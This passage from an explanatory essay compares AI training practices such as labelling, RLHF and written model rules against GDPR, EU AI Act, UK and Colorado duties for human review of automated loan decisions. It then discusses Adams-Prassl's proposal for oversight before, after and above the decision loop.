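The table compares five practices with the legal duties. "Satisfies" means that a practice can meet at least part of a duty by itself. "Supports" means that it helps meet the duty, but someone also has to do something else.

| Duty | Labelling | RLHF | Written rules for the model | Retraining on corrections | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(1): a person takes part in the decision | Irrelevant: it ends before the person applies | Irrelevant: labellers compare sample outputs | Irrelevant: software still evaluates the applicant | Irrelevant: it only changes the model for later applicants | Irrelevant: a second model is more automation |
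| GDPR Article 22(3): a person reconsiders the decision | Irrelevant: labellers never hear the applicant | Irrelevant: nobody reopens the case | Supports: the reviewer can check the decision against them | Irrelevant: it doesn't change the past refusal | Supports: they can gather documents, but a person must review the case |
| AI Act Article 14: people can oversee the system in use | Supports: it leaves fewer errors to catch | Supports: it can reduce harmful outputs | Supports: overseers can spot departures from them | Supports: it can repair faults that overseers find | Supports: they can raise an alarm, but people must be able to act |
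| AI Act Article 10: sound training data | Satisfies part, if careful and documented | Satisfies part, if the high-risk model learns from well-managed comparisons | Supports: they can make labels more consistent | Satisfies part, if the provider checks the corrections for bias | Supports: they can find suspect labels |
| UK Articles 22A and 22C: involvement, or safeguards | Irrelevant: building a system isn't involvement | Irrelevant: it precedes any decision about a person | Irrelevant, unless a simple rule settles the outcome | Supports: it can fix faults that reviews reveal | Irrelevant: they can't supply the human judgement |
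| Colorado: meaningful human review | Irrelevant: labellers haven't seen the applicant's evidence | Irrelevant: nobody reconsiders the decision | Supports: they can help the reviewer understand the output | Irrelevant: it doesn't reconsider the past decision | Irrelevant: the rules bar AI from assisting |

The law is settled on the applicant's right to human intervention under Article 22(3), the UK's requirement that a human be involved in taking the decision, Colorado's definition of human review, and the AI Act's separation of labelling from oversight of systems in use. Colorado's rule against AI assistance comes from regulations that were not yet final in early December.

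Other entries are inferences. The Court of Justice has not ruled on whether labelling could take a decision outside Article 22(1), but its reasoning in *SCHUFA* makes it very unlikely that labelling could. No court has decided whether feedback in training could be a built-in oversight measure under Article 14. Article 10 mentions annotation and labelling but not preference comparisons, which seem close enough to count. The ICO's exclusion of design work is a regulator's draft opinion. The entries marked "supports" are mostly based on what would help a reviewer or overseer in practice, and a lender that did none of these things might still comply.

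Written rules help meet more of the legal duties than labels do, because a reviewer can compare a decision with a rule. If the lender's policy says that one late payment with a documented medical reason shouldn't count against an applicant, the applicant can cite it and the officer can apply it. Nobody can cite 3,000 labels that roughly imply the same policy. Someone still has to apply the rule to the disputed case.

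### Adams-Prassl's alternative

The lawyer's argument about results is still a problem for the law, which requires a human in places where the human may achieve little. In *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, proposes replacing broad bans on automated decisions with rules for particular contexts. The EU's general right to a human decision has predecessors in a French law of 1978 and a German law of 1990. Adams-Prassl thinks the right's central problem is that lawmakers misunderstood the technical literature on the "human in the loop". *The Right to a Human Decision*, a related paper, concludes in its abstract that the right has failed at everything it was meant to do, from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting dignity.

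The proposal would give people influence at other points:

- Before the loop, the people whom a system will affect help to shape it.
- After the loop, a person can challenge an individual decision.
- Above the loop, people regularly review the system's overall effects.

A 2023 blueprint for regulating algorithms at work, by Adams-Prassl and colleagues, would require employers to consult workers' representatives about a system's design, configuration and use, and to publish a yearly assessment of its effects. A worker could get a written explanation of a decision, discuss the facts with a competent person and have a mistaken decision corrected.

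The blueprint would still ban fully automated decisions, but only for dismissals. Dismissal does unusually serious harm, and employment law already has to identify when it happens. The exceptions in Article 22 also leave it unclear whether an employer may automate it. Adams-Prassl and colleagues expect a narrow ban to produce better review, because people who must approve a large share of all decisions will probably rubber-stamp them. The EU has since adopted a targeted rule in its Platform Work Directive, which requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of a platform worker, such as an Uber driver.

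This approach could give some training-stage work a legal role. The lender might have to consult freelancers and consumer groups about how its labelling instructions treat irregular income. Like the underwriters, they would influence decisions about every later applicant. But the reason for consulting them is that they have to live with the system's decisions. The underwriters don't, and neither did the contractors who compared InstructGPT's answers, so existing labelling would not qualify just because humans did it.

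Some people will object that being judged by a machine insults their dignity, even if the machine is accurate and the appeals process is good. The blueprint accepts part of this objection, warning that managing people without human agency can violate their dignity and describing human agency as central to flexibility and empathy. If that helps to justify requiring a human for dismissals, a family refused a mortgage seems to have at least as strong a claim. Lawmakers could add mortgages to the list of decisions that only a person may make. But if they added enough kinds of decision, reviewers would again face more files than they could read, and signing each one after ten seconds would not protect anyone's dignity.

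A right to challenge a decision afterwards also depends on people using it. On the earlier figures, 3,920 of the 4,000 people refused each day never ask for a review. A yearly assessment might show that the model treats freelancers badly, but it would probably miss one applicant's wrongly recorded payment. Adams-Prassl and colleagues address part of this problem. Because some errors are visible only across many cases, they would let workers' representatives obtain data, with the workers' consent, and bring collective complaints. Loan applicants have no such representatives, so a consumer organisation would need similar powers.

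The proposal would change less than it seems to for many applicants, because a lender that relies on the contract exception in Article 22 can already refuse people automatically if it offers human intervention afterwards. The proposal would keep that review and add the consultation and the regular assessments. But applicants would lose the general prohibition, which requires the lender to justify automating the decision before it refuses anyone.
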